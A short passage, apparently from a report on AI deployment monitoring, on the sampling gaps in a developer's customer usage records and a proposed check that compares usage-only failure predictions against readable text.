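The usage records also have a selection problem. When customers reach a model through a cloud company, their usage data may stay with that company. Detailed records also come mainly from customers who use the developer's own tools, while a bank that runs agents with its own software may appear only as a series of unconnected requests. The developer could test how much these gaps matter by taking a group of customers whose text it can read, predicting their failure rate from usage records alone, and checking the prediction against the text.
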